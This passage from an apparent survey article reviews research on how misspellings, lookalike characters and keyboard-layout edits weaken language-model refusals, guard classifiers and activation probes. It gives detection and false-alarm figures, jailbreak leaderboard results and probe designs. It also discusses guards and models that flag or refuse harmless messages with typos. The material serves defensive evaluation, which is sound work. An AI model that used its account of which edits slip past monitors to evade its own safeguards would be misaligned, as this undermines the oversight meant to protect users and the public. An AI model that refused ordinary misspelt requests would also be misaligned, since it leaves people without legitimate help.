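Chang and colleagues tested 1,212 prompts that combined 91 templates with 300 requests. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was, then subtracted both. Pairs of models from the same pre-training run correlated more strongly than pairs from different runs on the same data, and the subtraction widened this gap from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a corrected correlation should not exceed 1 by much, the remaining correlation between different runs can't have been much above 0.48. Much of the agreement between runs therefore came from generally strong templates and generally easy requests.

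For spelling edits, the idea that models fail independently fits the evidence well. The same kinds of edit weaken many models, individual successes are unreliable, and cipher-like prompts transfer poorly. Independent failure alone doesn't explain why models agree on the hardest requests. Developers may give the same severe harms the most attention in refusal training, which would produce that agreement even if the models' representations had little in common.

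### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive test would use a fixed set of altered prompts that researchers created without consulting any model, and send every prompt to many models several times. A statistical model could then divide the variation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + M + R + E + V + ME + MR + MV

Here p is the chance of a harmful answer on one try and μ is the overall average. M, R, E and V are the effects of the model, the request, the kind of edit and the individual string. The last three terms measure how much the effects of edits, requests and strings differ between models. Clean text would count as one kind of edit and serve as the baseline.

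If specific strings transfer between models, V should be large compared with MV. If only kinds of edit transfer, E should be large compared with ME, while V stays small. If some requests are weak on every model, R should be large compared with MR. A test with 100 requests, eight kinds of edit, 20 variants of each, 20 models and ten tries would need 3.2 million answers, which is realistic given that the study by Angell and colleagues had about 2.1 million.

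No published study appears to make this division for spelling edits, though several make part of it. Chang and colleagues used fixed prompts on many models and separated templates from requests. Biroli has separate terms for the request and the altered variant, but none for differences between language models. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model with terms for the language model, the attack strategy and the prompt. Prompts varied with a standard deviation of 1.92 on the log-odds scale, so if one prompt had a 10% chance of success, a prompt one standard deviation easier would have about a 43% chance. But each prompt combined a request with its wording, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of the request from that of the wording.

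### Models without subword tokens

Byte-level models offer a more direct test of the tokenizer explanation. They process text as bytes, the small numbers in which computers store characters, instead of subword tokens, so there are no whole-word tokens for an edit to split. Such a model receives "bread" as five inputs and "braed" as the same five in a different order. Replacing the "a" with its Cyrillic lookalike gives six inputs, because the Cyrillic letter takes two bytes.

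The best comparison would train a byte-level model and a BPE model on the same pre-training text and the same clean refusal examples, then measure

D = (altered − clean)_BPE − (altered − clean)_byte

where each term is an attack success rate. If fragmentation is the main cause, D should be clearly positive, because the edits would weaken the BPE model's refusals much more. If the gap in refusal data is the main cause, both models should weaken by similar amounts and D should be near zero. The two models would also have to read the altered text equally well. Otherwise, the byte-level model could look safer only because it misunderstood more requests, or less safe because it understood more of them.

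Comparing one BPE model with one byte-level model would not be enough. In Chang's experiment, estimating a data set's overall non-refusal rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, which fell to 1.99 points with three pre-training runs. If the new models varied as much, the difference between their altered-text rates would have a standard error of about five points, larger than most of the effects of misspelling in SORRY-Bench.

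Some byte-level models save computation by grouping bytes into longer patches, starting a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. A misspelling makes the next byte harder to predict, so it could split a familiar word into more patches, just as it can split a word into more tokens. A test of the tokenizer explanation should therefore include a model that processes every byte separately.

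## Tests of filters and internal probes

An altered request may have to get past a guard classifier, which checks the text before the main model answers, or a probe, which reads the main model's activations. Both usually produce a score, and a message raises an alarm if its score is above a threshold set by the developer. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share below it. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also causes more false alarms, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate don't mean much without each other. Altered spelling can lower the detection rate and raise the false-alarm rate at the same time.

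### Why a guard can fail where the main model understands

A guard has to check every message quickly and with little computation, so developers usually make it much smaller than the model it protects. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists two versions of its Prompt Guard 2 filter, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares 35 open guards with up to 15 billion parameters, many of them with less than one billion. Models of that size read altered text badly, as Qwen3-0.6B did in the maths tests by Zhuo and colleagues. Labelling a message is easier than solving a maths problem, but a small guard still needs to recognize the words.

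The guard may also use a different tokenizer from the main model, so the same edit can break up a word for one and not the other. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares five tokenizers, three from language models and two from models that turn sentences into vectors. It reports that character edits changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as word edits at the same noise level. Part of that gap arises because altering a tenth of the letters affects far more than a tenth of the words. Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to such noise than those that use smaller pieces.

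Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) found in *TokenBreak* that classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers were vulnerable to small spelling changes, but those with Unigram tokenizers were not. WordPiece is related to BPE, while a Unigram tokenizer compares possible ways to split a word and picks the most probable. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer a Unigram guard when two guards are otherwise equal, though they rarely are. The Unigram classifier for prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) detected only 35.6% of the unaltered attacks, against 62.2% for the BPE one. Schulz and colleagues also cite separate work aimed at Unigram tokenizers, so choosing one doesn't replace testing. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* mentions a refined tokenization strategy against altered spacing and fragmented tokens.

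Training is another difference. A guard that starts from a language model has been trained on some messy web text, but it learns what counts as harmful from a much smaller set of labelled examples, which may be mostly clean, so it can come to depend on blunt wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, with thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms. Llama Guard 3, an open guard from Meta, flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the softest. The requests were correctly spelt, so the result is only indirect evidence about typos. Still, a guard that needs an explicit word to raise its score is likely to do worse when that word is misspelt.

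A threshold that works well on one kind of text may fail on another. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), thresholds that gave prompt-injection detectors a 1% false-alarm rate on one source did not carry over to others. One detector scored harmless documents so high that keeping false alarms at 1% meant missing more than 98% of the attacks hidden in documents. The detectors' failures could not be predicted from how different the texts were, as measured by a separate classifier. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold set on clean text will still work on text with typos just because the typos look minor.

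### Dedicated guards and altered Russian text

Oblakov and colleagues made HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a guard for Russian and English, by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on 464,092 labelled messages. About 8% of these were altered versions of harmful and harmless messages, which the team had added. The guard labels text without normalising it first.

One of the test alterations imitates the common mistake of typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, which turns хлеб ("bread") into "[kt,". This is closer to a cipher than to a typo because a reader has to know both keyboard layouts, though many Russian speakers recognize common words in this form. An early version of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests written this way. Its training examples had turned some letters into punctuation marks, while the test left those letters in Cyrillic, so the guard hadn't learned some of the test's substitutions.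 After the team made the training and test substitutions match and rebalanced the altered training examples, the released version missed 12.5%.

The two versions also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. A separate experiment on earlier versions gives better evidence of the training data's effect. When trained without examples of text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, the guard missed 62.6% of requests altered this way, compared with 35.7% when trained with them. It had evidently not learned to recognize this alteration from other kinds of altered text.

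On the 450 harmless requests that the team altered, the released guard's false alarm rate also rose, from 5.3% before alteration to 13.9% after, a factor of about 2.6. The rate on the full clean set was only 1.6%, but that set included thousands of requests that had no altered version, so using it as the baseline would overstate the effect. The miss rate tripled, from 4.1% to 12.3%. The table gives both error rates in percent for each kind of change.

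| Change | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| All lower case | 4.6 | 3.3 | No |
| All capitals | 7.0 | 17.3 | No |
| Random capitals | 13.6 | 19.3 | Yes |
| Added symbols | 9.9 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Symbols in place of letters | 12.2 | 12.7 | Yes |
| Russian in Latin letters | 8.1 | 13.1 | Yes |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 12.5 | 26.2 | Yes |
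| Informal rewording | 30.7 | 10.7 | No |

Without rewording, which is not a character-level edit, the average miss rate is 9.7%. False alarms are the larger problem for people who type carelessly. The guard flagged about one in six harmless messages written in capitals, even though such messages are perfectly readable. Even the training examples did not solve this. Over six rounds of added data and one change of training objective, Oblakov and colleagues repeatedly found that the guard could catch more altered harmful requests or flag fewer altered harmless ones, but not both. All these versions had 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger model might avoid the trade-off.

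The same team ran other guards on these requests, so guards of different sizes within a family can be compared. The table shows percentages for some of these guards. The false-alarm rates for clean text again cover a wider set of requests than those for altered text.

| Guard | Missed, clean | Missed, altered | False alarms, clean | False alarms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14 | 21 | 7 | 12 |
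| Qwen3Guard 4B | 9 | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 12 | 31 | 3 | 5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38 | 16 | 7 | 24 |

Larger guards in both the Qwen3Guard and YuFeng families missed fewer altered requests. In the Qwen3Guard family, however, the alterations raised the miss rate by seven to nine points at every size, so the larger models' advantage came mostly from better moderation in general. In the YuFeng family, larger size also reduced the effect of the alterations, which raised the miss rate by 19 points for the small guard and 11 for the large one. Llama Guard 4 caught more harmful requests after alteration than before, but it also flagged about a quarter of the altered harmless requests, which suggests that it tended to treat strange text as unsafe regardless of its meaning.

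### Large models as moderators of Chinese text

The Chinese benchmark SinoGlyphBench tests whether the largest general models moderate altered text well, as they should if model size were the main problem. Wang and colleagues instructed twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to act as moderators and label messages as hostile to a group, abusive in another way, benign, or too dependent on missing context to judge.

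The benchmark contains 980 messages. Each has altered versions that replace some characters with their visible parts or with lookalike symbols from other scripts. The same model judges the original and the altered message with the same instructions, so differences in topic or difficulty can't explain a change in its errors. Many messages appear in several conditions, which gives 176,916 pairs in all.

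Altering the text raised the miss rate for harmful messages by 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 7.3) and the false-alarm rate by 4.7 points (95% interval 3.4 to 6.1). These intervals account for repeated use of the same messages. Annotators had recovered nearly all of the altered characters, so people could still read the text.

Accuracy fell by only five points, from about 50% to 45%, but many individual decisions changed. The models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text. These figures imply that about 12% of all decisions went from right to wrong and about 7% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but that affects both versions of the text, so it shouldn't raise the average error rates. Accuracy on the original text was low partly because the labels were unclear. Human annotators often disagreed about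 them before discussing the cases.

Wang and colleagues also tested the words that determined a message's label separately from the words around them. Altering only the deciding words reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, altering only the surrounding words reduced it by 2.1, and altering both reduced it by 8.5. The number of altered characters explained little of the gap between the first two results. But false alarms rose by about five points when either group was altered alone, so unusual characters anywhere in a message made the models more likely to call harmless text harmful.

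Results also depended on whether the models received the messages as text or as pictures. With text, the models kept 76.2% of their correct decisions when messages contained symbols from other scripts and 83.6% when they contained split Chinese characters. When ten of the models received the messages as pictures, the order reversed, to 80.7% and 78.1%. The shapes were the same in both tests, so part of the difficulty must come from how models process unfamiliar character codes. Pictures introduced their own reading errors and were not a general solution. Warning the models that the text might be disguised raised the share of correct decisions they kept by only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points.

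The models also transcribed the text and gave their interpretation of the message, which let the researchers locate the first visible mistake. In 24.8% of cases the model misread the characters, in 12.0% it read them correctly but recovered the wrong message, and in 32.8% it recovered the message but gave the wrong label. The exact shares depend on how closely the transcription has to match the correct one. Many of the labelling mistakes would also have occurred on clean text, but even large models can read a message correctly and still give it the wrong label.

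### How ordinary typos affect probes

A probe avoids some of a separate guard's weaknesses. It uses the main model's activations, so it shares that model's tokenizer and draws on everything the model has computed about the text. It also takes very little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, reports that probes usefully complemented separate classifiers in detecting cyber misuse, but that both had trouble with inputs unlike their training data.

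Many probes read only the last token of the user's message, because its activations can combine information from everything before it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that, in each of three models, last-token readings identified harmful prompts better than first-token readings or an average over all tokens. In *Latent Undertow*, David and colleagues tested how ordinary typing mistakes affect such readings.

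#### A large local shift

The researchers first simulated neighbouring-key typos in 100 harmless prompts and compared the activations with those for the correct text. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and chose typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. They measured the change as the angle θ between the activation vector x for the correct text and the vector for the misspelt text.

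At the typo, the vectors rotated by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, while their length hardly changed. For comparison, the vectors at the end of two different prompts to Llama were 34.6 degrees apart on average.

A linear probe scores an activation vector x as w · x + b, where w and b are learned in training. If an edit rotates x by an angle θ without changing its length R, the score changes by at most 2R‖w‖ sin(θ/2). At 50 degrees this limit is about 0.85R‖w‖, which can be enough to move a harmful message below the threshold. The actual change depends on the direction of the rotation, and even a large rotation may have no effect if it moves x at right angles to w.

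Within about ten tokens, the disturbance fell below 15% of its size at the typo. When a typo was ten tokens from the end of a message to Llama, the final vector rotated by only 4.7 degrees, which lowers the factor from 0.85R to 0.08R. Replacing a final question mark with a full stop rotated the vector more, by 7.9 degrees, because the punctuation mark was right next to the reading point.

#### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

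David and colleagues trained a probe on Llama's last layer to separate malicious messages from harmless ones, using 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. To test it, they added an average of 3.3 small typing, capitalization and punctuation errors to each message, mostly near the end. People make each of these mistakes by accident, but the combination was a stress test, not a sample of how users type.

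At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many malicious messages. Resetting the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because 85.4% is already the detection rate at a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the altered text.

The edits lowered the probe's AUROC, a common summary measure of how well it ranks malicious messages above harmless ones, only from 0.998 to 0.993. This small drop almost concealed the loss in detection because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a deployed probe has to work at one with few false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the edits reduced detection by 2.8 percentage points instead of 12.

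A more complex classifier at the same position did no better, losing 12.5 points, so the weakness came from the probe's position rather than its simplicity.

#### Reading a few tokens later

The disturbance from a typo fades with distance, so a probe can avoid most of it by reading further on. The researchers added about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message and trained the same kind of probe to read at the end of that text. At that point, the model can still draw on the whole message. The readings are also more consistent because the added text is always the same.

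While processing a message, a model stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache. The system makes a temporary branch from this cache and runs the probe's extra tokens, which the user never sees. It then discards them and generates the answer from the original message. For a single request to Llama, the extra tokens took less than 4 milliseconds. With 32 requests at once, they added 71 to 135 milliseconds to the batch.

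| Probe on the last token | Detection, clean text | Detection, altered text | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Trained on altered text | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Read after the added text | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

Reading the probe at a later position removed 95% of the loss, and training on altered examples removed about 70%. Reading later also doesn't require the developer to anticipate which mistakes people will make. Much longer additions could dilute the evidence of harm as well as the typo. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, 50 harmless tokens after a prompt lowered a detector's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, from 86.3 to 85.0, and 200 tokens lowered it to 81.5. David and colleagues saw no such drop with their short addition, probably because they retrained the probe at the new position.

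#### Errors throughout the message

Another remedy is to combine scores from many tokens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes several ways to do so. A mean probe averages the scores of all T tokens, (1/T) × Σ z_t, where z_t is the score at token t. An attention probe takes a weighted average, Σ a_t z_t, with learned weights a_t. David and colleagues compared related designs on the edits near the end and on a harsher test with typos in about half the words. The table shows the drop in detection, in percentage points, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

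| What the probe reads | Edits near the end | Typos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Last 16 tokens, averaged | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, highest values | 0.5 | 3.9 |

An average over the message barely changes when the edits are close together, because most of the tokens are undamaged. If half the words contain typos, many of the readings are disturbed, and averaging gives them the same weight as the rest. Attention can give more weight to the useful tokens, but every part of the message is near an error, so some loss remains. The last-token probe did better on this test than on the first, presumably because fewer of the errors were right next to the token it reads.

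Typos throughout a message can also affect refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared three models' answers to clean and altered versions of 100 prompts. It judged that the models had understood the same request in 94.6% of pairs but had given equivalent answers in only 76.6%. Among the 294 pairs with malicious prompts, 15 changed towards compliance, mostly in the harsher test, and 12 towards refusal. The net change towards compliance was only about one percentage point, but the individual changes mean that a probe and the model's own refusal can fail on the same kind of text.

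The probe results come from one layer of one model. They also depend on new messages resembling the training data, which affects detection more than the typos do. The researchers tested the probe on each dataset after leaving that dataset out of training. Across the seven datasets that contained both kinds of message, the average detection rate for clean text was 38.9% at a 1% false alarm rate. Taking the probe's reading after the added text raised the average to 47.2%. Altered spelling then lowered it by three to five points, so a probe that resists typos can still miss most attacks from an unfamiliar source.

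### False alarms among ordinary messages

A 1% false-alarm rate looks low until it meets ordinary traffic. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 400,000 contain typos, and 100 of those 400,000 are truly harmful. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 4,000 harmless messages with typos, 40 times the number of harmful ones. The share of flagged messages that are harmful is

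precision = (D × p) / (D × p + F × (1 − p))

where D is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of messages that are harmful, here 100/400,000 or 0.025%. With the original probe's clean detection rate of 97.4%, precision is 2.4%. At 85.4% it is 2.1%. The typos let about 12 more harmful messages through, but in both cases about 98 of every 100 alarms are false.

Catching every harmful message would raise precision to only 2.4% if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would still leave 400 false alarms, four for every harmful message. At the 13.9% rate that HiveTraceGuard-Pro reached on altered harmless requests, there would be over 55,000. That test used requests on sensitive topics, so the rate should be lower for everyday messages. On real harmless traffic, however, versions of the guard in *PGuard* (2026) still blocked an average of 3.7%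 to 5.1% of text queries, or 37,000 to 51,000 per million. Since most flagged messages would be harmless, it makes more sense to send them to a slower, more accurate check than to block them all.

Updating the main model can also change a filter's false-alarm rate, even if the filter stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that routine updates shifted a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, while its AUROC changed little. If the rate doubled, the service in the example would have 8,000 false alarms among its misspelt messages instead of 4,000. Estimating the rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts after each update caught most of the damaging shifts. A service whose users often make typos should include misspelt messages in that set.

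## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots can change a filter, a threshold or the model itself at any time, often without telling users, so a test result describes the product only as it was when tested. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model three days later over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The model returned under the same name on 1 July, after a fix for the jailbreak.

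### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four flagship models that summer through their companies' own programming interfaces (APIs). *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 360 requests for help, 72 in each of five areas: cyberattacks, explosives, chemical weapons, biological weapons, and radiological or nuclear weapons.

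The researchers collected 67 techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something around it (such as a persona), 17 transform the text or turn it into another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages. All are static, meaning nobody adjusts them in response to the model's answers. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. After two smaller screening rounds, an attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one area.

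| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The highest cost is more than a hundred times the lowest. The last two figures are statistical lower bounds, since the search found nothing. The prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual costs. Changing the assumptions changed the prices but not the ranking.

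Weak refusals of unaltered requests don't explain the gap. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests unaltered ten times, Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran", but adds that this doesn't certify them as secure. An attack that worked on a quarter of the requests would have failed the first screening round. In the Best-of-N experiments on 2024 models, by contrast, one harmful answer in up to 10,000 tries counted as a success. A model could therefore have no universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test and still occasionally answer a harmful request if a user keeps changing the spelling.

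#### No separate result for spelling

At least one of the 17 transformations, homoglyph substitution, is a character-level edit. Timm and colleagues also name Base64 and ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. They don't publish the full list, and they remove the techniques' names from the results to avoid helping attackers. Readers therefore can't find a separate figure for homoglyphs or tell whether the tests included ordinary typos.

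If the program was equally likely to choose each transformation or none, about 56 of the 1,000 random attacks contained homoglyphs. Each of those also contained a technique to carry the request, such as a role-play story, so a success would not have shown that the lookalike letters were responsible. The researchers do have a measure that could separate the two:

lift = success rate of attacks with the technique − success rate of attacks without it

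Because the program chose techniques independently, this difference estimates what each one adds on average. Timm and colleagues publish the estimate for some techniques without naming the techniques. Governments, AI developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted results.

If homoglyphs were in the random pool at roughly that rate, the leaderboard still indicates that including them among dozens of other static attacks didn't produce a universal jailbreak for the two strongest models. The effect of homoglyphs on Grok and Gemini is unknown. The researchers never applied two transformations at once, because models often can't understand the result.

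### Other rankings and system cards

The security company F5 also ranks models, and its ranking in August 2026 agreed with FAR.AI's at both ends. F5 (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The newer Grok 4.7 ranks third on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, so a company's position can evidently change a great deal between versions of its model.

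Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models for the industry consortium MLCommons and published the results in October as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Attacks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. The researchers keep the attacks secret and publish results only for broad categories, partly so that developers can't train models to pass the test. They tested no closed commercial products, so their results don't cover the filters that surround those products.

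Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the models refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. A model trained to reject odd-looking text would do well on altered harmful requests, but it might also reject harmless messages with typos. To detect this, a benchmark would have to alter harmless requests in the same way.

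When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card describing its safety tests. No system card appears to give a separate result for text with misspellings or lookalike characters. The closest evidence on recent commercial models is the study of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by Moshood and colleagues, who confirmed only a few harmful answers.

### Protection varies by topic

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models with companies' cooperation before and after release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined. Finding an attack that worked for biological misuse took an expert ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

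The effort a jailbreak takes can vary almost as much within a single model. In the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies described a model that his team jailbroke in about five hours for biological misuse but in about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to companies' extra work on a few high-risk topics. This helps explain why public evidence conflicts, since a system card can show strong protection on those topics while users post failures on others.

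FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in two models. This doesn't contradict the institute's record, because the two organizations tested different models and FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks, while the institute's experts invent new ones when known attacks fail.

FAR.AI's data show that companies apply their outer filters unevenly. The table covers the more technical half of the 360 requests and gives the percentage that each API blocked, in unaltered form, before the model produced any text.

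| Area | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100 | 80.6 | 97.2 | 80.6 |
| Chemical | 100 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 38.9 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100 | 19.9 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Explosives | 100 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyber | 100 | 80.6 | 0 | 0 |

All four companies blocked most of the biological requests, and the random search found no universal biological jailbreak in any of the models, including Grok and Gemini. But filters can't fully explain the differences between models. OpenAI's API blocked only 2.8% of the chemical requests, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal chemical jailbreak either, so its refusal training or checks on its answers must have stopped the attacks.

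A misspelt request may therefore meet different defences depending on its topic. In GPT-5.6 Sol, a biological request would usually have to get past a filter first, while a chemical one would usually reach the model. Claude Fable 5's API blocked every unaltered request in the table, so those tests don't measure how well the model's own refusal training works.

In a public competition, the AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability, measured by its score on a difficult science test, and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so the score accounted for about 10% of the variation). The Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not. The same could happen with altered spelling.

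### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for Constitutional Classifiers, one of its production safeguards. These filters are trained on artificial examples that a model generates from written rules about what is allowed. The tested versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results offer no evidence about misspelt requests on other subjects. Anthropic says the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

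That system checked requests and answers separately, and some harmful answers looked innocent without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. This gives a second chance to catch harmful requests that are misspelt, because the answer is usually in ordinary spelling.

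An exchange classifier for every conversation made the filtering 50% more expensive, so the researchers built a cascade with two stages. First, a probe screens every exchange at almost no extra cost. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also examines the exchange. The system then combines their scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

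In December 2025, the researchers ran the cascade alongside the live system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, 55,000 would get a closer check and 500 would be refused. Since a false alarm from the probe leads only to another check, the developer can set the probe's threshold low. This should help with text containing typos, which often causes false alarms.

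The design may also be less fragile than probes that read only the last token. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, and in use it keeps a running average. David and colleagues found that averaging the last 16 tokens prevented most of the loss from typos near the end of a message. But Cunningham and colleagues don't report a separate result for altered text, so this advantage is an inference.

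To measure robustness, testers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the strategy got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No strategy reached that level on all eight questions.

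Testers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in the previous generation in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if the discoveries were independent. The count alone is therefore modest evidence of improvement. The result also depends on who is testing. Expert testers outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, which used two classifiers and no probe, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

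### Typing errors among real users

Most altered text that reaches a chatbot is probably accidental. David and colleagues cited an estimate that over 40% of real messages contain typing or grammatical errors. *PromptSet* (2024) gives a lower figure for the prompts that programmers write into their software. A spell-checker found almost 28,000 apparent errors in the English prompts, and 16,989 remained after the researchers removed capitalized words and words with underscores, which were often names or code. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33–40% to be real mistakes, which implies a typo in roughly one prompt in eight.

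The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first also counts grammatical errors and programmers may take more care with a prompt that they intend to reuse. They do make it possible to estimate how far a safety test on clean text might be off. If a share t of harmful requests contains typos, the rate of harmful answers in use is

rate = (1 − t) × clean rate + t × misspelt rate

In SORRY-Bench, misspelling raised the rate at which older models complied with unsafe requests by about three percentage points on average. If 40% of requests in use contained typos, a test on clean text would understate the compliance rate by 1.2 points; if one in eight did, it would understate it by about 0.4. Accidental typos would therefore make little difference to such a test, unless they had a much larger effect on a particular model. This estimate does not cover people who keep altering a request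 until it works.

According to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, people often swap letters because their two hands get out of step. In "teh", different hands type the "h" and the "e" on a standard English keyboard. Typing slips account for the first two families of edits, but not for a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word. Such a letter is stronger evidence of intent than a swap, though someone who switches between two keyboards could type one by accident.

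A large share of the prompts in *PromptSet* also began or ended with spaces, tabs or line breaks. OpenAI's documentation warns that these can lead to poor tokenization and worse performance. Unlike the space in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, they normally come before the label for the assistant's answer, so they may not weaken refusals in the same way.

### Incidents and published guidance

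There doesn't appear to be a well-documented public case of altered spelling alone leading a chatbot to give seriously harmful help. This absence is weak evidence of safety, because companies keep most conversation logs private and a victim or investigator may never learn how someone worded a request. Attacks on older filters are better documented. In 2018, for example, phishing emails used zero-width characters to get past Microsoft's checks.

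The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the main risks of language models. In August 2026 it again put prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents of it. Cyber Security News reports that the list draws on 7,714 AI-related security incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%, so the order mostly reflects expert opinion. Prompt injection also covers many methods, so its rank does not show how often attackers alter spelling.

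OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention*, a guide for developers, lists "typoglycemia-based attacks", which scramble the letters of each word except the first and last. To detect them, it suggests fuzzy matching, which looks for words similar to those on a list. The guide is mainly about hidden instructions, such as those in an email that an AI assistant processes, but a filter for harmful requests could use the same method. A matcher that relied on fixed first and last letters would confuse "form" with "from" and miss "rpoblem", which people can still read.

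## Trials of countermeasures and what they cost

Developers can clean up altered text before a model reads it, train the model to refuse it, or have a separate model check it. These measures also affect people who misspell words by accident or spell them differently on purpose. A full trial therefore has to count both harmful answers to altered requests and refusals of harmless ones, but many published trials count only the harmful answers.

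### Normalisation

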